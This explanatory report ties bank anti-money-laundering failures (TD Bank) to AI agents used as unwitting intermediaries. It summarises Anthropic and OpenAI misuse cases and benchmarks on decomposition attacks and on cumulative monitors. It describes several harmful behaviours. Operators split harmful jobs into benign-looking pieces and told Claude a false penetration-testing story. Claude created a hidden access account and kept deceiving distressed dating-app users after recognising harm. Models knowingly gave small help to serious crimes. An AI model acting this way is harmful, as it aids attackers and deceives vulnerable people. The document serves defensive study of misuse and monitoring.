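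TD's penalties came to just over $3 billion. The Justice Department imposed a fine of $1.43 billion and a forfeiture of $452 million, and FinCEN imposed a $1.3 billion penalty. Smaller penalties from two banking regulators counted towards these amounts, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024). The journal also notes that TD admitted only the facts in its plea agreement, so some of FinCEN's findings remain allegations, including its estimate that the bank failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions. TD accepted five years of probation and outside monitors. Its main US retail bank can't open branches or grow its assets without a regulator's permission, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *TD Bank to Pay Historic $3 Billion Over AML Compliance Violations* (2024).

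TD spent $561 million on the repairs in 2026 and expects to spend $350 million to $400 million in 2027, when it plans to finish management's share of the work (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank*). It also hopes to open 100 US branches by the end of 2028 if regulators agree. Two former mid-level employees received prison sentences in July 2026 (Ni, 2026, *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme*). A former Florida branch employee has pleaded guilty to laundering about $4.8 million in return for small bribes (Appel, 2026, *Former Florida TD Bank employee admits laundering millions for Colombian criminals*).

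### Do the rules work?

TD neglected its duties, so its failure doesn't show whether the rules work when a bank follows them. US institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year, and British ones filed roughly 870,000 in the year to March 2024. But Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2017 that investigators looked further into only about 10% of the reports filed in the EU.

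Most alerts never become reports. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large US banks, 19 banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed some 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up about 4% of the reports. Analysts may have missed real laundering in some of the unreported alerts, so the share of false alerts is hard to know. Automation can reduce the work but can also discard the cases that matter. The bank that Willkie describes used a system that automatically closed a very high percentage of its alerts, including some that needed a closer look. Bank of America's fine has also made compliance officers more wary of leaving monitoring to technology without proper oversight, according to Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance*.

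Authorities recover very little criminal money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that they seize around 0.2% of the money that criminals launder through the financial system. Europol put final confiscations in the EU at about 1.1% of criminal proceeds in 2016.

The New Zealand researcher Ronald Pol argued in a 2020 article that anti-money-laundering rules might be the world's least effective policy experiment. He estimated that they affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. Both figures depend on guesses about how much criminals earn and what banks spend. But even if the rules affected ten times as much money as Pol estimated, criminals would still keep about 99% of it.

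Defenders of the rules reply that seizures are a poor measure because they don't capture the laundering the rules deter or the reports' value as intelligence. There is decent evidence that the reports are useful as intelligence. In a 2020 study by the US Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, about 72% of staff surveyed at six federal law enforcement agencies had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in their investigations. The banks' figure of 4% misses much of this use, since investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. But a report may be useful to an investigator without changing the result of the case.

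The TD case offers some evidence of deterrence. Sze tried numerous banks and took most of his money to TD because its procedures were by far the loosest. TD's AML managers acknowledged in 2019 that other banks' controls were driving the Colombian withdrawals to TD. The launderers responded to strict banks by moving to a lax one, where Sze spent about $57,000 on gift cards for employees, roughly 0.01% of the money he moved. This kind of deterrence reduces crime only if launderers run out of lax banks or find it too expensive to get past the strict ones. Pol's critics are probably right that recoveries understate the benefits, but nobody has measured deterrence well enough to show that the benefits exceed the costs.

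The direct cost to banks seems bearable. The Government Accountability Office examined eleven US banks and found that compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest and less than 1% at the three largest. The rules also burden customers, particularly those who lose an account. British banks closed more than 340,000 accounts in 2021–22, compared with about 45,000 five years earlier, although money-laundering concerns don't account for all of the rise. Banks have an incentive to close accounts too readily, because a regulator may fine them for keeping a launderer, while losing an innocent customer usually costs them little.

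Governments have started to challenge banks' account closures. For contracts made since 28 April 2026, British banks must generally give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation before closing an account, with exceptions where they suspect serious crime. US federal prosecutors have reportedly demanded the names of customers whom banks dropped and the reasons, according to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026).

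### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

US regulators want banks to spend less effort on procedure. Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End Developments in Anti-Money Laundering* describes guidance FinCEN issued in 2025 that was meant to make suspicious activity reporting less burdensome for banks. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a broader change: regulators would judge AML programmes by their effectiveness rather than by "mere technical compliance" (FinCEN, 2026). Once a bank had properly established a programme, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious deficiencies in how the bank ran it. Covington's *FinCEN Proposes Reform of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) predicts a significant change in how regulators supervise banks. TD's failures would presumably still count as serious, but a regulator might have less power to intervene while such problems were small. The rule was still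 a proposal in late August, according to the consultancy BDO.

A second proposal, from November 2026, concerns companies that open several accounts. FinCEN had already excused banks from identifying and verifying a company's real owners every time it opens an account, and the proposal would write that exception into the regulations. It would also confirm that banks can ask for more information about owners where they see a risk, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is also considering higher reporting thresholds and may take account of how long a bank has known a customer. BDO notes that an August 2026 rule permanently exempted US companies from reporting their owners to the government. Banks therefore have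 one less way to check what a company tells them about its ownership.

Large penalties have continued in the meantime. American Express was fined $350 million in October 2026, partly for allegedly failing to properly detect and report $13 billion in potentially illicit activity, according to Law360's *Amex Fined $350M Over Anti-Money Laundering Lapses*.

The EU is centralising its supervision of money-laundering controls. Its new Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt began work in July 2025 and is due to start supervising some of the riskiest financial institutions directly in 2028. From July 2027, an EU regulation will bar businesses from accepting cash payments above €10,000.

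## Three operations in which Claude did part of the work

Banks report suspicious customers in confidence, so outsiders rarely learn what a bank saw unless a case like TD's reaches court, but some AI companies publish what they find. Anthropic has released several reports on people who misused its Claude models, and three of the operations in them bear on whether an agent can be an unwitting intermediary. In one, spies had Claude break into computer networks. In another, an Iranian developer had it write surveillance software. In the third, the owners of a network of dating apps had it pose as thousands of people looking for a partner.

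The surveillance software and dating app cases come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), where the company warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found. They are decent evidence that such operations happen, but not of how often, because Anthropic chose which cases to publish. Anthropic gives each group a code beginning with GTG, for "generative threat group".

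### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming agent. A group it calls GTG-1002 was using the agent to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Only a handful of the attempts succeeded, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). VentureBeat puts the number at four.

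The operators falsely told Claude that they worked for legitimate cyber security firms and were testing the targets' defences. According to a shorter summary of the case by Anthropic, they also told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm. The story was plausible because companies pay outsiders to attack their systems and report the weak points, which is called penetration testing. Testers and spies use many of the same programs, and the main difference is whether the target has agreed. Claude seems to have had only the operators' word that the targets had.

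The group also built software around Claude Code that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and handed them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, told Congress in December 2025 that the group had also spread the work over many accounts (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

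Once an operator had entered a target, Claude explored the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. It also collected passwords, copied data and sorted it by intelligence value. The operators stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from looking around to breaking in. In one example, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours, and an operator then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and choosing what to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and Graham compared the arrangement to a team of ten with one human manager. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

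Anthropic says Claude cooperated because it carried out the parts "without access to the broader malicious context". That is convincing for a copy that was given only a single network scan to run, but less so for the operation as a whole, because Anthropic also describes Claude keeping track of the work over several days and documenting each attack from beginning to end. In the database example, Claude created a hidden account for getting back in later and ranked the stolen records by their intelligence value. A penetration tester might create such an account to prove it was possible, but would have little reason to rank a client's secrets this way. So some copies of Claude probably had much better evidence of the operation's purpose than others. Anthropic hasn't published the transcripts that would settle this.

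One of Anthropic's automatic detection systems flagged the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity the company could confirm, and staff began to investigate. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told VentureBeat that each request looked legitimate in isolation and that "only in aggregate did the attack pattern emerge". At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate no human team could have matched. Anthropic could detect the attack from the pattern of requests, without an incriminating sentence in any one conversation, much as banks rely on patterns in their monitoring.

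Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified organisations attacked by the group and worked with the authorities. It also shared technical details with other AI companies. It attributed the campaign to China partly because of the targets and the infrastructure the group used to hide its location. The operators had also kept Chinese working hours, including lunch breaks, and observed China's national holidays.

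### Doubts about the campaign

Several security specialists were sceptical when Anthropic published the case in November 2025. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who asked why the models gave these attackers what they wanted 90% of the time while everybody else had to put up with flattery, refusals and nonsense. It also quotes Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, who said the attackers weren't inventing anything new. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that Beaumont also complained that Anthropic had released no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that help other defenders look for the same intruder. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement a marketing stunt.

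The academics in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* were milder. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought much of the account was plausible but probably overstated. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen said the AI coordinated the steps while humans supervised the critical decisions. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought the attacks were trivial but was alarmed that the AI had largely coordinated them itself.

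The 80 to 90% figure deserves some of this doubt. Anthropic derived it from request volumes and patterns of activity and published no calculation. The day after publication, the company also corrected its summary, which had claimed thousands of requests per second. Tentler's objection now looks weaker, though. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes criminals who stole data from about 200 customers of a software company, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. It also lists indicators of compromise for several operations, which partly addresses Beaumont's criticism.

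How unwitting Claude was depends much more on the false story and the split tasks than on whether it did half of the work or nine-tenths. Ajao found the description of task splitting plausible, but he had only Anthropic's account to judge by. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, has an entry on the campaign, but it also relies on Anthropic's report, which it cites.

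### The surveillance software

Claude had a better chance of recognising the purpose of its work for GTG-30006, an Iranian developer who used free accounts in 16 organisations with one operator each. The developer was building software to spy on people inside Iran, along with fake login pages and tools for copying mailboxes. Some of the web pages used to deliver the software were about ways around censorship, and others used the name of an invented Farsi news brand. The intended victims were probably people looking for uncensored news, although Anthropic doesn't identify any. Anthropic found that the developer used Claude to write and test the tools, not to run live operations.

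Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests that were openly malicious. Its safeguards performed "less consistently" when the developer split the work into smaller requests and spread them over later sessions. Anthropic describes these as individually benign web-development requests, but doesn't say how many requests of either kind the developer made or how often Claude refused the smaller ones. The case therefore shows that splitting the work helped the developer, but not by how much. That is easier to measure in controlled tests.

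The same report describes similar operations. Claude refused when two units linked to Iran's security agencies openly asked for profiles of people or for propaganda, but it often helped them write surveillance software. A weapons group in northern Yemen divided its work on missile guidance so that no single session revealed what it was building. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. In a Chinese police case, Claude refused to produce a report on people the state considered troublesome, but the user got much the same material by asking again in another way, without needing to hide the purpose.

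Claude could plausibly have helped lay out a web page without any sign of what the page was for. But a fake login page that passes on whatever visitors type is suspicious whatever the wider project, though not conclusive, because companies do build such pages to train their own staff. A careful reader would probably have found evidence of the purpose in only some of the pieces.

The refused requests were also evidence of intent. Nearly everyone who asks for help with a web form is harmless, but someone who has just asked for malware is a much greater risk. A new session normally has no record of the earlier refusal, so Claude treats that person like any other new user.

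Anthropic eventually banned the accounts, used what it had learned to improve its safeguards, and shared its findings with partners in government and industry. It doesn't explain how it discovered the developer. Banning an account doesn't disable finished software. Anthropic acknowledges this in another case, where a consultant used Claude to build a telephone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service and the system kept running on the service's own computers.

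### The dating apps

The dating network, GTG-15001, was closer to ordinary consumer fraud. A China-based studio ran more than 20 apps and advertised the service as fully human, but Claude ran most of the profiles. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas and at least 25,000 people who had talked to them. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that time, or roughly two every second and an average of at most 94 per person.

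People in the United States swiped through the profiles as they would on any dating app. Matching and messaging used up an allowance, and users paid to refill it. The studio therefore made money by keeping conversations going, and it profited from personas that never got tired or lost interest.

The studio's standing instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. They told it never to reveal that it was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Anthropic says that neither the deception nor the payments were visible from inside any exchange. That is easy to accept for the payments, but the order never to admit to being automated was at least a clue to the deception. A legitimate companion app might give the same order to maintain a fiction its users have chosen. The difference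 was that the studio had promised its users real people, and Claude did not know this.

In a small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified harm in its reasoning but stayed in character anyway. Some of these exchanges involved users who had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Anthropic doesn't say how many such cases there were or quote the reasoning, so Claude may have worked out the fraud or may only have recognised that the conversation was bad for a vulnerable person. Either way, Claude wasn't unwitting about that harm, and more information about the studio might not have changed what it did.

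Claude couldn't make a live video call or follow somebody on social media, so the studio recruited gig workers by invitation. It mixed their profiles into the same feed as the AI personas, with about one real person for every three personas. When a user matched with a worker, a smaller AI model from another company proposed three replies and the worker tapped one. The studio paid workers for each message, video call and follow, and they could withdraw their earnings once they reached a low threshold.

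Anthropic doesn't say what the workers knew. They must have realised that software was suggesting their replies, but may not have known how many of the other profiles were fake. They were useful to the fraud because a user who had doubts could ask for a video call and meet a real person, which made the rest of the app more believable. Linda's translation work had a similar effect on her.

The studio also used Claude to help build the apps, which generated fake likes and visitors and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude wrote those parts. If it did, the coding sessions would have contained far better evidence of fraud than the conversations, because there is no reason to track such suspicions in a companion app whose users know they are talking to an AI.

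Other companies' models edited the profile pictures, rated faces for attractiveness and suggested the workers' replies, so no single AI company saw the whole operation. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts, many of them obtained through resellers, and informed the other AI companies. It also passed details to Apple and Google, whose app stores carried the apps.

### How unwitting was Claude?

A human mule who learns something in one conversation remembers it in the next. Linda, for example, connected a survey question with her job because she remembered both. In these operations, "Claude" was a very large number of separate sessions, most of which had no access to the others. The same model could therefore be unwitting in one session and recognise the harm in another on the same day.

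The copies of Claude that ran single scans for the spies were probably the most unwitting. They had a believable story and a small task, and a human tester could easily have gone along with it. The copies that documented whole attacks had enough material to doubt the story. In the Iranian case, Claude usually refused when the purpose was plain, so its failures came mainly from missing information or from clues it didn't put together. A copy playing a dating persona typically didn't know the decisive fact about the studio. But in the exchanges where Claude identified harm in its reasoning, it was closer to what the FBI would call a witting mule.

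Requests can also look ordinary when the user has stated their purpose elsewhere. In another case from the September report, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and prepare tender documents, probably for Russian government and defence customers. Anthropic calls each request "individually mundane" and says this makes such activity particularly hard to detect. But the manager also had Claude write briefings for the bureau's director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Claude wouldn't have needed to guess the purpose in those sessions, though a system that judges only the latest request could still miss it.

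### Users who don't know either

The person giving Claude its instructions may be unwitting as well. Anthropic's example is Biopreparat, the Soviet programme that developed biological weapons. Most of its thousands of researchers assumed they were doing basic or defensive research because nobody had told them the overall goal. Ken Alibek, who became its first deputy director and defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned the true purpose only after they were promoted to an inner circle.

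Anthropic draws the comparison with scientists who use its models, but it also fits Claude to some extent. The copies that scanned networks for the spies also did real technical work while mistaken about its purpose. But a scientist at Biopreparat could discuss the work with colleagues over several years, while a copy of Claude might see only one task.

An unwitting user could be harder to detect than a dishonest one. If Claude asked such a scientist what the research was for, the answer would be honest and consistent but wrong. Banks have the same problem with money mules, who may sincerely tell them about a new job. An identity check wouldn't help much either, just as it wouldn't have exposed Claire.

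One of Anthropic's biology cases shows that a company may be able to establish little about a user's intent. A researcher in a national programme used Claude to redesign toxins, mostly with a medical justification, and asked it to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. That request is a warning sign, but a cautious employer or ordinary scientific secrecy could explain it. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researcher intended harm. It banned the account for using Claude from a country where the company doesn't offer it, so it didn't have to determine what the research was for.

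### A similar case at OpenAI

OpenAI has described an operation in which the unwitting intermediaries were people. In October 2026 it banned accounts that Russian operatives had used in an influence campaign across Latin America. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the campaign "Dark Clark". The operatives had set up a fake organisation, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region, and recruited local people to do research for it. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded these employees "had no idea" they were working for a Russian operation. Much of what the centre published appeared to be their own original research.

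ChatGPT probably had better evidence of the operation's purpose than the employees did. The operatives used it to create fake leaked documents. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that they also used it to write updates for their bosses. The employees presumably saw only assignments that made sense for a research centre. An AI model can therefore have more information about a scheme than some of the people involved. Criminals may tell it things they would hide from a human employee, perhaps because they don't expect it to report them.

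OpenAI has also found a case similar to the dating apps. Claims Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) summarises OpenAI's February 2026 report on accounts that used ChatGPT alongside other tools while posing as a dating agency, law firms and US officials.

### What company reports leave out

Nearly everything known about the three Claude operations comes from Anthropic, including Graham's statement to Congress and Klein's interviews. Outsiders have corroborated parts of some other cases. Microsoft published its own report in July 2026 on a method that Russian spies used against hotel guests, and the investigative project All Eyes On Wagner helped confirm who was behind a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Anthropic cites no comparable outside confirmation for the espionage campaign, the surveillance software or the dating apps.

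Anthropic has reasons to make the cases look impressive. It published the September report while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story. A dramatic case that ends with a ban can make the model look capable and the company watchful. But Anthropic had little to gain from the embarrassing admission that Claude recognised harm to distressed users and kept flirting with them, so that part of the account is probably more reliable than the estimates of how much work Claude did.

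Anthropic sees only what happens on its own service, so it often can't tell whether a tool worked, how much money victims lost or what another company's model contributed. It also decides for itself what counts as misuse. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that AI companies are making value judgements for society "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight".

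The reports can't include operations that nobody detected. The spies made thousands of requests and the dating studio ran thousands of personas, so both left patterns that Anthropic could detect. Someone who asks an agent to book one courier would leave almost no trace. Published cases are therefore likely to overrepresent large, persistent operations and miss the small errands in which an agent would be least aware that it was helping with a crime.

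## Experiments on whether agents notice a harmful purpose

Unlike company reports, controlled tests can measure how often an agent fails to notice a harmful purpose. Researchers write harmful tasks, give them to an agent in a closed environment, and count how often the agent refuses or finishes them. They call a fixed set of such tasks a benchmark.

### The same job, whole and in pieces

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested seven agents on DecompBench, a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks. The agents received the tasks first whole and then as a series of smaller requests. About 22% of the tasks are financial crimes, such as tampering with invoices or salaries, and others involve stealing data or falsifying audit records. The agents worked in a simulated company network with a database, file storage and a chat service.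 Afterwards the researchers checked the network for the changes that a successful crime would have made.

Between requests, the researchers cleared the agent's conversation history to imitate a criminal who uses a different account for each request. The agent could still find files from earlier steps, but it had no record of having made them.

Six of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5.3. The seventh used Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model that refused much less to begin with.

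| | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Six agents: refused | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| Six agents: completed | at most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B: refused | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B: completed | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The researchers counted a split task as refused if the agent declined any of its pieces. Split tasks had six pieces on average, and agents usually declined none of them.

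This was mostly because little in the individual pieces looked harmful. Three safety filters that saw each piece without the rest of the task rated about 97% of the pieces harmless. If the remaining 3% were spread evenly, about one task in six would contain a piece that looked harmful by itself (1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 17%). That is close to the highest refusal rate on split tasks, so the agents may have refused mainly when a single piece revealed the purpose.

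The completion rates are harder to interpret because splitting a job also makes it easier. Kothamasu and colleagues tested a weak Llama model with its safety training removed, and it refused none of the whole tasks but couldn't complete any of them. Some of the rise in completed crimes therefore comes from simpler steps, so the fall in refusals is the better measure of what the agents failed to notice.

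GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers attributed this to overthinking rather than caution. Across the seven agents, refusals caused 3% to 32% of failures on split tasks, and the agents' mistakes caused the rest. More competent agents would presumably make fewer mistakes and complete more of the crimes. The researchers ran the larger models through the benchmark only once, so small differences between them mean little.

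### Why it helps to read the requests together

A monitor is a second AI system that reads an agent's work and can stop it. Suppose a user asks an agent to book couriers to twenty pensioners' homes, one request at a time. A monitor that judges only the latest request gives every booking the same low suspicion score. A cumulative monitor also rereads the earlier bookings each time. After five bookings, it can detect that every address belongs to an elderly person, and the score rises.

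The simple monitor computes a score s(qₜ) from only the request at step t, while the cumulative monitor computes s(q₁, …, qₜ) from all requests up to that step. Each monitor raises an alarm the first time its score reaches a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more crimes but also interrupts more honest customers.

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, presented at the 2026 ICLR conference, tests this idea on 4,634 tasks. The tasks included agent tasks, requests for images and ordinary questions, each also split into harmless-looking pieces. Without a monitor, the split versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. A small, cheap monitoring model that had carefully written instructions and read the requests cumulatively achieved a defence success rate of 93%. It did better than Llama Guard 4, a purpose-built safety filter, and o3-mini,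 a reasoning model, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by half. It also remained effective when the researchers mixed in many unrelated requests. They concluded that guarding against split tasks is "surprisingly easy".

A detection rate means little without a false alarm rate, because a monitor that flagged everything would catch every harmful task. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors on 582 harmful and 583 harmless agent tasks from the same collection, allowing each monitor to flag at most 10% of the harmless ones. They also recorded whether the first alarm came at a useful moment. The results below are for monitors built on Google's Gemma 4 model.

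| What the monitor did | Harmful tasks flagged | First alarm at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% |
| Read everything so far and judged the tasks together | 96% | 17% |
| Read everything so far and judged the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Picked out key quotations, then scored those | 93% | 50% |

When the monitor read the whole sequence, it missed about 4% of the crimes instead of 22%, with the same 10% limit on false alarms. That limit still allows it to interrupt one legitimate task in ten, which would be a lot for a company whose customers are nearly all honest.

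The simple monitor caught a slightly surprising 78%, partly because many of the agents did something openly harmful well before the last piece arrived. The pieces in DecompBench seem to have been better disguised, so a cumulative monitor might do worse there than these figures suggest.

Pramod and colleagues define the right time for an alarm as a window, W = [E, O], from E, the agent's first commitment to anything harmful, to O, the action that achieves the criminal goal. In one of their examples, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a phishing email and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68, so an alarm at message 1 would be too early and one at message 71 too late. Nearly all the badly timed alarms on split tasks were early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm. The second monitor in the table scored worst partly because it tended to raise its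 alarm at the user's request, just before the agent acted on it.

An early alarm is much better than a late one for preventing crime. But whoever reviews an early alarm has less evidence, and might reasonably dismiss it or cut off an innocent customer.

On most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations in which the agent declined at the first harmful point. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because the agent did nothing wrong. A company looking for dishonest customers might want some of these flags, since the user did ask for something harmful.

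Showing a monitor more history isn't always enough. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four standard safety filters on 2,653 harmful jobs split into steps. The filters flagged fewer than 5% of the jobs from the first step alone and between 15% and 27% from all the steps together. The largest of three related filters did no better than the smallest, so size wasn't the problem. The filters saw only the instructions, not the agent's actions, and were probably trained to judge single messages. Pramod and colleagues also cite a study by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland of agents that spread a hidden task over several software changes. In that study, giving a monitor more history failed on its own, but a monitor that kept track of growing suspicion caught the agent.

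### Pieces in different places

A cumulative monitor needs access to the sequence of requests. If the twenty courier bookings come from twenty accounts, and the monitor keeps a separate history for each, it evaluates every booking without the earlier ones, though its ability to judge a sequence is unchanged.

Brown and colleagues propose a defence that keeps each user's most recent requests and checks whether they are harmful in combination. Kothamasu and colleagues point out that this fails when the user opens several accounts or splits the task between different models. A company can sometimes link accounts through other evidence, as Anthropic did with the spies who used Claude, but only on its own service. If the requests are spread across several providers, each has only its own share, and a better monitor at one provider wouldn't give it the others' requests.

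The monitoring results above come from single conversations, so they don't show how well a company would link accounts. DecompBench comes closer because it cleared the history, but it tested the agents and not a monitor. The 93% and 96% figures are best read as what a monitor can achieve when it has the whole sequence.

### Refusing at the first step

Even when all the information is in one place, an agent may look for harm only at the beginning of a task. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* covers 300 computer tasks in which the user's instruction is innocent but the danger appears along the way, for example on a phishing page. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did something harmful on 73% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on 48%, while most of the open models exceeded 90%. The scoring was somewhat strict, because a task counted against the agent if any of three attempts went wrong. When either Claude model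 refused, it almost always did so at the first step.

The results were worse when agents worked in a team. In one common design, a coordinating agent breaks the job into subtasks and a second agent carries them out on the screen. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 carrying out the subtasks, the harmful share rose from 73% to 92.7%. The coordinating agent split these jobs as part of its normal operation, without a criminal arranging it, and the same process would also hide a dishonest user's purpose from the agent doing the work.

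To find out why, the researchers took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused when working alone but carried out as part of a team. They ran Sonnet alone again with three kinds of instruction:

- With the user's original instruction, it did harm on 12 of the 43 tasks (27.9%).
- With the full list of subtasks in place of that instruction, it did harm on 34 (79.1%).
- In the third version, Sonnet first tried to work out from the subtasks what the user wanted, and then followed its own reconstruction. It did harm on 37 (86.1%).

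The researchers chose these tasks because the team had failed on them, so the gap is probably larger than on ordinary tasks. Sonnet's 12 failures on instructions it had previously refused also show that its refusals depended partly on chance. Still, the comparison shows that the cumulative approach helps only if the subtasks, taken together, reveal the purpose. Sonnet had all the subtasks but couldn't recover the user's intent, because the list no longer contained the information that had made the danger recognisable.

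The coordinator had a better chance of noticing the harmful purpose than the agent doing the work. In a further test with 80 tasks, the coordinator refused 5 when it handed out work in very small steps and 15 when it had to describe the whole job in a single instruction. Writing out the complete plan seems to have made the risk easier to recognise. The agent doing the work refused only one or two tasks under any arrangement.

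Some models keep checking for harm after the first step. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, tested eight models on 375 harmful and 60 harmless tasks in a simulated environment. GPT-5 made 74.8% of its refusals after starting work, and GPT-5-mini made about half. For the other six models, the share was below 10%. Ma and colleagues also measured the share of a task's harmful steps that an agent carried out before it stopped. GPT-5 averaged 14%, compared with 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 79% for the small Qwen3-32B.

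Checking during the task therefore seems to limit the damage, although some apparent refusals may have been agents giving up on difficult work. It didn't help GPT-5 in DecompBench, where rechecking a harmless piece of a task would still have shown nothing harmful.

### Missing information and poor judgement

In most of the split tasks in DecompBench, the agent lacked the information that would have revealed the harmful purpose. A careful person given one piece and no history would probably have done the work too. In other tests, the agent had the information or could easily have obtained it, and continued anyway.

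*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* sorts the Claude models' failures into three kinds:

In an **inspection failure**, the agent never looks at the evidence. In tasks with harmful code, both Claude models read a project's introductory notes, relied on them and ran the setup program without opening it. The evidence was not in their context, but they could have found it by opening the program. Linda, the Home Office interviewee, made a similar mistake about her employer.

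In a **detection failure**, the agent sees the evidence but doesn't recognise it. Sonnet accepted fake pop-up windows as real system messages, while Opus often worked out that they were fake. Better reasoning helps in such cases.

In a **judgement failure**, the agent recognises the harmful content and continues. Opus identified a website as a gambling platform and then wrote the trading strategy guide the user wanted. In other tasks it read abusive messages word for word before forwarding them, apparently treating this as neutral delivery. An agent that treated payments the same way would be very useful for moving criminal proceeds.

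Ma and colleagues found signs of poor judgement on a larger scale. Before each harmful task, they asked the model whether the task might cause harm, and the models put the probability above 99%. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only about 40% of those tasks when it had to choose its own tools, and Qwen3-32B refused 16%. The question may have prompted the answer by drawing the model's attention to harm. Even so, the models could evidently connect the request with a possible harm when asked, though nobody asks them in normal use.

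Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports new tests in which Claude operated a computer through its screen. Both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were unusually easy to misuse in this setting. In some cases the models were "knowingly supporting—in small ways—efforts toward chemical weapon development" and other serious crimes. "Knowingly" means that the models had the relevant information. Anthropic's summary of the finding doesn't describe the help they gave or how often they gave it.

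Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported the finding alongside Anthropic's view that the risk is low but not negligible. That rating comes from Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* and covers harmful actions that an AI takes largely on its own. The report excludes threats in which deliberate human wrongdoing is central, so the rating doesn't measure how likely criminals are to get help from Claude.

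On a separate set of 112 openly malicious computer tasks, each tried twice, both Opus models refused about 88%. They agreed to the rest, even though nobody had split the tasks up to hide their purpose.

Poor judgement is easier to correct than missing information, at least in some settings. In Anthropic's programming tests, Opus 4.6 refused 83% of malicious requests by default and 99.6% once Anthropic added instructions and a reminder to consider whether a file was malicious. Its success on legitimate and borderline requests also rose, from 92% to 96%.

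Other tests gave weaker results. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* tested a similar safety instruction on 50 tasks that Opus 4.5 had always failed. The share of tasks with harmful results fell from 100% to 50% for Opus, but only from 98% to 84% for Sonnet. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 570 long tasks, some of which split a harmful goal into safe-looking parts, and also found that the benefit of such instructions varied by model.

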